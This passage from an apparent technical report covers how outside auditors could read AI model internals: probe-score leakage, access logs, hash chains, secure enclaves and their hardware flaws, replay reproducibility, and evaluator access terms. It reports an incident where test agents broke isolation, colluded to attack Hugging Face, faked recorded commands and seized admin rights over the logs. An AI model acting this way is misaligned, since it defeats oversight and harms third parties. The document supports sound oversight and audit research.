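People who run statistical databases have long known that two answers can together reveal private information that neither reveals alone. Suppose a gate reports only how many conversations a probe has flagged as mentioning an illness, and never answers about fewer than 1,000 conversations. The auditor asks about a set of 3,000, and the answer is 360. She then asks about the same set without Ana's conversation, and the answer is 359. The rule allows both answers, but together they show that the probe flagged Ana's conversation.

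Scores from hidden states combine in the same way. Take a hidden state with two entries, (3, 5). One probe adds the entries and returns 8, and another subtracts the second from the first and returns −2. Adding the two scores gives 6, which is twice the first entry, so the first entry is 3 and the second is 8 − 3 = 5. With 8,192 independent linear probes on one token, an auditor could rebuild the whole hidden state and then try to recover the text. A gate that returns "only scores" therefore has to limit how many different probes an auditor may run on the same token, or round the scores heavily.

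Commercial providers have already had to deal with combinations of features. The attack by Carlini and colleagues cost one-tenth as much when a query could use both logit bias and log probabilities, so they suggested allowing either but not both. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly stopped customers from combining log probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt. Rules like this barely hinder an auditor who can use each feature separately, but they cover only the combinations that somebody has thought of.

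Differential privacy, which Tlaie and Farrell recommend for audit results, deals with combinations more generally. The holder adds random noise to each answer, and a number ε limits how much any one conversation can affect what the auditor sees. Adding or removing a conversation may change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. For an average of n scores between 0 and 1, replacing one conversation moves the average by at most 1/n, so the holder can use noise with a typical size of

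1/(nε)

With ε = 0.1, the noise in an average over 3,000 conversations is about 0.003, which hardly matters for a fairness gap or an error rate. For a single conversation it is 10, or ten times the whole range of the score. The auditor can therefore still measure averages, but she loses her best chance of finding rare events, such as a backdoor that shows up in one conversation out of 3,000.

The ε values of successive answers add up. One answer at 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, but after 100 such answers the total is 10 and the factor is about 22,000, which is too large to protect anyone. The holder therefore has to set a total budget and stop answering when the auditor has used it up. This guarantee covers the conversations but not the weights, because the weights affect every answer and averaging over conversations doesn't hide them.

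A budget also has to cover all the information released, whichever account received it. Two auditors who pool their answers, or one who returns the next year, can combine readings that the holder approved separately. Nie and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the public model that a private one started from can also use that knowledge to narrow down the scores the interface withholds. Before approving a new request, the holder needs to know what it has already released about the same model and the same conversations, and to whom.

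## Recording access and proving what was recorded

A model holder must record every reading to keep track of what it has released, and an auditor who doubts the holder needs a way to check that record. Chip makers have long had a method for recording what a processor does. The way this method saves space is a useful guide to what a record for a language model would have to contain.

### How a processor's path becomes a record

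Arm's (2024) manual for the ETM-M33 tracing unit describes a circuit that sits beside a small processor and records its path through a program without halting it. Sending out every instruction would take far too much data. Most instructions follow one another in order, and the engineer already has a copy of the program, so the unit mainly records interruptions and branches, where the program could go more than one way.

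Suppose a loop has ten instructions, and the last one jumps back to the first unless a counter has reached zero. If the loop runs 100 times, the processor executes 1,000 instructions, but in principle they can all be reconstructed from 100 yes-or-no answers about whether it took the jump. The debugging software steps through its copy of the program and uses one answer each time it reaches the jump. Jumps whose destination the program calculates as it runs take more space, because the record must include the address. An engineer can learn from the ETM-M33's record which instructions ran, but not what data they worked on.

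Engineers can also filter the recording, for example by starting it at one address and stopping it at another. The ETM-M33 has no address comparators of its own, so it relies on up to four comparison signals from the processor.

Data can still arrive faster than the unit can send it out. The ETM-M33 has a buffer of only 64 bytes, which overflows if events keep arriving on every cycle. RISC-V's *Trace Control Interface Overview*, part of the specifications for an open family of processor designs, says that the encoder should then drop data until there is room again, because tracing normally shouldn't disturb the program. The encoder then sends a synchronisation message, which signals to the decoder that an unknown amount of data is missing. A designer can instead let the encoder stall the processor, which avoids the loss but changes the program's timing.

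The trace can go to a trace bus for capture off the chip, as Arm explains, or to memory on the chip. RISC-V's on-chip store is a circular buffer, so a long recording may overwrite its beginning.

The synchronisation message is worth adopting in audits, because a record with a marked gap is safer to rely on than one with an unmarked gap. Recording branches is not worthwhile for an ordinary transformer, because it performs essentially the same operations for every token, whether it is writing a recipe or a threat, and only the numbers differ. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because their routers choose which experts process each token. Recording which 8 of 256 experts a token used takes only 8 bytes per layer, but it doesn't show what those experts computed.

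### Access logs and execution traces

An execution trace is a time-ordered record of what a system computed. An access log is a record of who read or changed which internal state, when, and under what permission. The holder needs a trace to tell a regulator why the model refused Ana's question, but needs an access log to tell the regulator whether an employee looked at Ana's hidden states, because even a complete trace doesn't record who read them. The per-request records in Language Model Security Modules are closer to a trace because they give the rule and score behind each refusal.

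Opening a stored trace gives someone access to internal states, so the access log should record it. The log must also include any change someone made to an activation during a run for anyone to be able to reconstruct that run later.

The table shows an invented entry for the audit in which an auditor runs a lie detector on 3,000 transcripts. Several fields contain a hash, which is a short fingerprint (typically 32 bytes) of some data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

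| Field | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | A gap in the numbers points to a missing entry |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02 to 14:09 UTC | Investigators can compare it with other records |
| Person | Auditor 17, with the key that signed her request | A shared account would hide who acted |
| Permission | Certificate 92, rule 4 | Reviewers can check that the rule covered the request |
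| Operation | Read | A write would also need the vector she inserted |
| Location | Hidden states after layer 20, all tokens | This is what the program could reach |
| Model | Hash of the weights; versions of the serving software | "Layer 20" means little without them |
| Inputs | Test set B: 3,000 transcripts, no customer data | Customer data may need a separate permission |
| Program | Hash of the approved lie detector | It identifies the computation exactly |
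| Released | 3,000 scores, two decimal places each | The holder can add up what has left over time |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused requests matter too, as they may reveal attempts to get around the rules |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 48,212 | It exposes later changes to the log |

The "Location" and "Released" fields have to be separate. The lie detector read every number in layer 20's hidden states, but the auditor received only 3,000 scores. A log with just one of these facts would make her access look much wider or much narrower than it was.

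The "Model" field addresses a problem described by Dehghantanha and Homayoun. In their example of the financial adviser's AI assistant, the regulator saves transcripts and the version name the provider reports, then learns that the provider has since updated the model. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. A hash of the weights provides one part of that link.

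If a log identifies a customer's message by a plain hash of its text, someone with access to the log can confirm a guess about what the customer wrote. Anyone who suspected that Ana had written "I have diabetes" could hash that sentence and look for a match. A random reference number avoids this, as long as the holder keeps the list that connects numbers to customers separate from the log.

### How much of a run to keep

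An access log is small, but a full execution trace of a large model is not. For a model with 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes a number, each token takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.31 megabytes. A million tokens take 1.31 terabytes. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision, so the trace becomes larger than the model after about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. This counts only one vector per layer and leaves out attention scores and everything inside the feed-forward networks.

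A holder can keep less in several ways. The sizes below are for the same model and a million tokens.

| What the holder keeps | Size | What an auditor can examine later |
|---|---|---|
| Every hidden state | 1.31 TB | Anything those states contain |
| Every hidden state, for 1% of conversations | 13.1 GB | The same, but only for the sample |
| 100 probe scores per token, two bytes each | 200 MB | Only what those probes measured |
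| The tokens, four bytes each | 4 MB | Any internal state, if replay works |

Sampling works for estimating how often common events happen, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If a backdoor affects 10 conversations in 30,000, a 1% sample has less than a 10% chance of including any of them. The holder shouldn't know in advance which conversations will be sampled, or it could treat them differently. The holder could instead save hidden states only when a probe's score passes a threshold, like the filters in processor tracing, but the record would then lack every case the probe missed.

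Probe scores take little storage and usually reveal less than hidden states. But nobody can apply a probe developed later to stored scores, so they suit continuous monitoring for known problems better than an investigation into a new one.

Keeping the tokens and recomputing the rest is the closest equivalent to processor tracing, with the weights in place of the engineer's copy of the program. The holder should keep the model's replies as well as the prompts, so that an investigator can feed the recorded replies back in instead of generating new ones, which might differ after a few words. She also needs the system prompt, any documents or tool results the model received, and any changes made to its activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that preprocessing, settings and hidden routing between models can also affect a replay. The holder also has to keep every old version of the weights,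 though at 140 gigabytes each they take far less space than traces.

Replay seems the best default for auditing a large service, perhaps with a few probe scores stored alongside the text. It requires keeping users' conversations for as long as an investigation might need them. Storing hidden states instead would not avoid that problem, because the text can usually be recovered from them.

### Why a replay gives different numbers

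Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers for each entry of a hidden state, and it may group them differently from one run to the next.

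Replaying a request can give different numbers even with identical weights, text and settings. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this happens mainly because the load on the server varies, and with it the number of requests in a batch. GPU programs group their additions partly according to batch size. If Ana's request shared a batch with thirty others at noon, replaying it alone at night can therefore give different numbers. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company disputes the common explanation that the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. It argues that a typical run of a language model contains few or no operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

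In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In one test, they ran the same prompts alone and in various batches. In another, they generated a response and then fed the prompt and response back in, much as an investigator would. They counted a pair as matching only if the logits were identical bit for bit. The table shows two of their models, with FlashAttention 3 in both vLLM modes. Vosti is a serving engine they built.

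| Test | vLLM, default | vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Vosti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, different batches (296 pairs) | 177 | 296 | 296 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, replayed response (384 pairs) | 53 | 384 | 384 |
| Gemma 3 4B, different batches (296 pairs) | 70 | 193 | 296 |
| Gemma 3 4B, replayed response (384 pairs) | 5 | 5 | 384 |

Batch-invariant mode uses GPU programs designed to give each token the same result regardless of the other requests in its batch. It worked perfectly on Llama, but on Gemma it did no better than the default mode on replayed responses. Switching to a different attention program raised Gemma's result from 5 to only 192. One reason for the poor performance on Gemma is that FlashAttention 3 uses the longest conversation in the batch to decide whether Gemma needs a certain masking step, so another user's long prompt can change how the GPU processes a short one.

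Vosti fixes its GPU programs in advance, whatever the load, and reuses cached keys and values only after checking that the preceding tokens match exactly. Qin and colleagues wrote machine-checked proofs that these choices keep the logits identical, assuming that the compiler and the GPU behave correctly. All 5,488 comparisons on seven models matched. The guarantee holds only for a fixed model, software and type of hardware on a single GPU, which excludes the largest models. It also doesn't show that the answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned zeros would be reproducible too.

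Making outputs reproducible can slow a model down a lot. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. The developers of the serving engine SGLang later cut the loss to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%, with some matrix multiplications running 36 times slower. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its reproducible system adds only about 1.8% to latency. This may not contradict the other results, because latency is the time one request takes, while throughput is the amount of work a busy server completes in a given time.

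Making even a sample of conversations reproducible for an audit can slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that making one of eleven simultaneous requests reproducible cut the batch's throughput by 56%. The LLM-42 system instead generates tokens at normal speed, checks those that need to be reproducible, and goes back if the check fails. CoRun pads batches to a constant shape, because most fast GPU programs already give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape. Sending the sampled conversations to a separate server would be simpler still.

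Many audits don't need identical numbers. A probe score of 0.813 instead of 0.814 matters only if the threshold lies between them. Zhang and colleagues submitted prompts twice under default settings, and their safety monitor reached different decisions on 0.8 to 6.3% of the pairs. In batch-invariant mode, all 5,964 pairs agreed. Replaying recorded text would probably produce fewer disagreements than the test under default settings, where the two copies of a prompt could also receive different replies.

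Exact reproduction is most valuable when the auditor doesn't trust the holder. While serving Ana's request, the holder could hash the hidden states of an agreed layer and give the auditor the 32-byte result. If a dispute arose months later, a replay would have to produce the same hash, so the holder couldn't substitute a different model or conversation. This works only if the replay matches the original bit for bit. With an ordinary engine, the two sides would have to compare the hidden states themselves and agree beforehand on how large a difference to accept.

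### Protecting the log from later changes

A holder that controls its own access log could delete an embarrassing entry. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

Hₙ = hash(entryₙ, Hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 48,213, its hash changes and no longer matches the old hash stored in entry 48,214. The holder could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash, which a computer can do quickly. To prevent this, the holder has to regularly give the latest hash to someone else, such as the auditor or a regulator. After that, it can't change any entry up to that point without producing a hash that differs from the one it gave them. That hash also shows that the entries existed by the date it was handed over, whatever times they contain.

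Checking a hash chain means going through all its entries, which is slow and exposes other people's audits. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. For a log of eight entries, the holder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. It lodges only the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the holder sends the auditor the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the lodged root, entry 3 was in the log. For a log of a million entries, she needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The holder can also use a few hashes to prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

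Neither method can show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If an employee uses a colleague's key, the log will preserve the wrong name. The holder could also keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor, each with a valid root. The auditors can detect this only by comparing roots or by requiring the holder to publish one root for everyone.

The most serious gap is access that is never logged. If an engineer copies hidden states directly from the GPU's memory, there is no entry to alter, and the chain remains valid. An auditor can keep signed receipts for her own readings and check that they are all in the log, but she has no receipts for what the holder's staff read. Independent checks, such as comparing the amount of data that left the server with the amount in the log, help a little. A stronger solution is to make the program that writes the log the only route to the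 internal states, and to prove that no other route existed.

### Proving which software ran, with debugging off

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. The processor can also produce an attestation, a statement of which software it loaded there and with what settings, signed with a secret key inside the hardware. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash of the loaded software with the hash of a version she has approved.

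The settings matter because manufacturers provide ways to debug enclaves during development, and anyone who can debug an enclave can read or alter what is inside. Intel and AMD both put this information in the signed statement:

- **Intel TDX** protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its attestation includes a bit that shows whether the virtual machine is in debug mode. In that mode, the host computer can read and change the machine's private memory.
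- **AMD SEV-SNP** includes the virtual machine's policy, which has a bit that permits debugging. If it is set, the host can ask the chip's security processor to decrypt the machine's memory.

In both designs, a set bit shows only that the host could have looked inside. An auditor should still reject the attestation, because the host would have had a way to read every activation without being logged.

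Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the GPU needs protection as well. Nvidia's H100 has three settings. With confidential computing off, the GPU works normally. With it on, the GPU blocks outside access to its protected memory, encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor, and disables the performance counters, which could leak information about the computation. The third setting, for developer tools, works the same way for the programmer but turns the protections off and the counters on, so engineers can find out why a program is slow. Evidence collected under that setting shouldn't count as confidential.

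Auditors can still study activations with hardware debugging turned off, because software hooks are part of the program inside the enclave. But that program could also send activations to the wrong person, and turning off debugging doesn't prevent this. Attestation identifies the program only by its hash, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to that hash. The hash describes what the processor loaded at the start, so it may stay the same even if an attacker exploits a bug later.

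An enclave could close most of the gap in the access log if the model and the gate that controls readings both ran inside it with debugging off, and the gate logged each reading before releasing any data. The host would still store the log and could restart the enclave with an older copy, so the parties would still need to store hashes of it elsewhere.

### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for running tests on a model when the company won't show its weights and the auditor won't show her questions. It works in these steps:

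1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the data.
2. An enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key, and provides an attestation that includes the public part of the key.
3. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company then sends its model to the enclave in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with her tests.
4. The enclave hashes the model and the tests, runs the tests in an isolated area, and produces a single overall result.
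5. It publishes an attestation that ties the result to those hashes in a transparency log, a public record that others can check.
6. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded the model with the same hash. The reply comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

The last step deals directly with a dishonest company substituting one response for another. Without this step, the auditor would have to infer the substitution from statistical patterns.

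The prototype used Amazon's cloud service Nitro Enclaves, which runs on CPUs rather than GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared it with an uncompressed 16-bit version on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | GPU without an enclave, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
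| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The 4-bit model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs on ordinary processors without an enclave, so the enclave did not cause the lower score. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 in their introduction and conclusion, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubled the cost of using that processor. They expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the total overhead to as little as five times, but they did not build that version. They also noted that such GPUs did not support spreading a protected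 model over several chips, which matters for a 70-billion-parameter model because its 140 gigabytes of weights don't fit in the 80 gigabytes of a standard H100.

If a model is too large, the system can compress it inside an enclave and attest that the smaller version came from the original. The company may then deploy the original with the smaller version's audit result. But the attestation doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and the difference in their general knowledge scores is a reason for caution.

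All three benchmarks tested the model's outputs. In principle, the same design could test its internal states, since the auditor's program runs next to the model and could apply a probe and return one average score. The company wouldn't see the probe or the test questions, so it couldn't train the model to pass. The company would have to accept a program it hadn't read, which is easier when only one number can leave the enclave. Nobody appears to have tried this on a large model.

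### Flaws in the hardware

All these proofs depend on the chip keeping its secrets, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections. Schnabl and colleagues cite three attacks:

- **CipherLeaks** (2021) exploited the way AMD's encryption turned the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted text. A host that watched the encrypted text change could work out secret keys without decrypting anything.
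- **Heckler** (2024) used false interrupts from the host to make a protected virtual machine run code at the wrong moment, which could let an attacker bypass its login checks. It affected both AMD and Intel designs.
- **BadRAM** (2025) made a memory module report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same memory. The host could then get around AMD's protections and make an altered virtual machine pass attestation.

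In October 2025, researchers published another attack, TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can falsely attest that debugging was off or that an approved program was running.

An attacker who can read an enclave's memory may steal the company's weights and the auditor's questions, but a test result may still be correct. If the attacker can forge attestations, the result proves nothing. An access log whose root is stored elsewhere still can't be changed afterwards, but the auditor can no longer be sure that the approved gate wrote it.

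Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware. Attestations identify the firmware version, so a verifier can reject machines without the fix. Recording memory traffic is harder to prevent, and Intel and AMD generally don't claim that their enclaves resist physical attacks of this kind. Schnabl and colleagues intend their system to withstand physical attackers, and rely on isolation and memory encryption to stop them. BadRAM and TEE.fail suggest that this reliance is too optimistic for the AMD and Intel alternatives that Schnabl and colleagues propose.

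They also propose running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to defeat every design that the auditor relies on. But each enclave needs its own copy of the model and the tests, so an attacker could steal both by breaking any one enclave. A company with valuable weights may reasonably refuse to take that risk.

Physical attacks are a particular problem for audits because the person best able to open the machine often works for the company being audited. An auditor relying on attestation should therefore ask where the machine is and who has physical access to it. A third-party data centre with controlled entry and sealed machines would make forgery much harder than a server in the company's own building.

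## Who gets access, and under which rules

An auditor can use the gates, logs and enclaves described so far only if a company gives her access. Until now, access to the leading closed models has depended mostly on what each company offered and what each evaluator negotiated.

### What evaluators have usually received

Most outside tests of closed models have used an API, often with more access than customers get. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during training) and the versions it was considering for launch. The testers included the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, the nonprofit METR, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers.

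Outside evaluators often had little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. That is enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design a new one or repeat one that went wrong. METR lists two later exercises that took three weeks each, but these covered only the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

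Evaluators have also gained access to reasoning text, or chain of thought, which a model writes before its answer and which companies often hide from customers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement. Reasoning text is very useful, but it isn't an internal state in the sense used here, because it consists of tokens the model has produced. It may also leave out whatever determined the answer.

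Deeper access has been patchy. Charnock and colleagues found earlier cases in which companies offered fine-tuning, log probabilities or some control over how the model picks tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, with details of how they worked. But Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The case for giving auditors activations rests on the lie detection and hidden behaviour experiments discussed earlier, which all used models with public weights.

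### Two scales for describing access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to study it:

- **AL1** lets evaluators query the model, its checkpoints and a version without safety training, read its reasoning text, and switch off its safety classifiers. They get at least 20 business days. This might suit a minor update.
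- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, log probabilities, control over sampling and the classifiers' responses, along with a detailed description of the company's own evaluation methods. It might suit a large jump in capability.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a training objective of the evaluator's choice, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Evaluators get more than 20 business days.

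Under the paper's general classification, observing activations is grey-box access, but the paper's list for AL2, the grey-box level, doesn't include them. A company could therefore provide everything on the AL2 list without showing any activations.

Charnock and colleagues think four safeguards could handle most of the remaining risk at AL2: interfaces that keep the weights on the company's servers, secure enclaves, confidentiality agreements and separation of duties. Companies might delay AL3 access until privacy-preserving tools work reliably, or until a decision to release a model depends on the result. For sensitive documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest secure file transfer, supervised reading rooms and a record of who opened what.

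*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels cover the whole company as well as its models, and each level has safeguards to protect the public from a dishonest company or an auditor under the company's influence.

| Level | Access to models | Duration | Safeguards | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, reasoning text, logits | Weeks to a few months | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Any deliberate concealment |
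| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, with all safety measures removable | Months | Cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs; auditors with several sources of income | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Several years | Payment from someone other than the company; an oversight body that reads unredacted reports | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
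| AAL-4 | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The assurance levels (AAL) and access levels (AL) don't match exactly. Logits are included at AAL-1 but not until AL3. At AAL-2, auditors use model internals to look for sandbagging, but the AL2 list doesn't include hidden states. More importantly, the access levels don't address lying by the company. An evaluator could have full AL3 access to a model other than the one customers use. AAL-2 auditors would check for this by comparing the two models' statistical signatures.

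*Frontier AI Auditing* treats AAL-1 as achievable now and recommends AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. It suggests that AAL-3 could be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment starts soon, but calls both dates uncertain. It estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year.

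### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of a company granting access under pressure. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

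The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such investigations, such as which models were involved, what instructions they had, and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, although that question may matter most for preventing a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

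The investigators worked almost entirely from text. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also couldn't query the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

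That precaution is understandable with a model that has just helped break into another company. But it also ruled out examining the model's activations, because someone would have had to run the model on the transcripts to recompute them. Replaying recorded text is much safer than restarting the agents, because the model doesn't choose any actions and needs no tools or network connection. OpenAI could have offered this on an isolated machine, though the investigators would have had to pick short passages because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

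The data improved because the investigators kept questioning it. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which began with about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted the limits of this selection in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Any auditor who receives two overlapping records can do this kind of check, even without access to the systems that produced them.

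The records were less secure. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents faked some of their recorded commands, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way, but can't rule it out. Regularly giving an outside party the log's latest hash would have reduced that doubt considerably.

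The investigators also needed AI to read so much material, and they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose agents had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. A model from another developer would have been more trustworthy, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor or running an open model on OpenAI's machines.

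OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment other than the credits. METR stands by its findings but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. An investigator with a legal right to return wouldn't have had to consider this.

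The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before release, so tests of the finished model couldn't have caught it. Some risks also depend on how a company supervises its models, which an evaluator with only API access can't see.

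According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources say that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, and that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

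The first detailed terms followed soon afterwards. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of these arrangements, using details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's terms.

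| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Relevant code and data, training runs with available reasoning text, queries to checkpoints |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed claims, models and periods; only approved employees |
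| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic gives newer partners less access. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish subject to redactions. METR is in the third.

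OpenAI's version has drawn more criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objecting that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI responds that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

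Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule may be more restrictive than it sounds. If an engineer says that a safety test was skipped and no document shows it, Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

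Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

Only one of these arrangements explicitly covers internal states. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. If this goes ahead as described, outsiders will read the activations of a leading closed model. Charnock and colleagues said in January that no external evaluator had piloted such access. But the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement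 looks much like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

METR's terms at Anthropic are less clear about access to activations. "Employee-like" access could include them, but Anthropic is keeping the model's architecture secret, and raw hidden states would reveal part of it. METR could still run approved probes and receive their scores.

### Depth and independence

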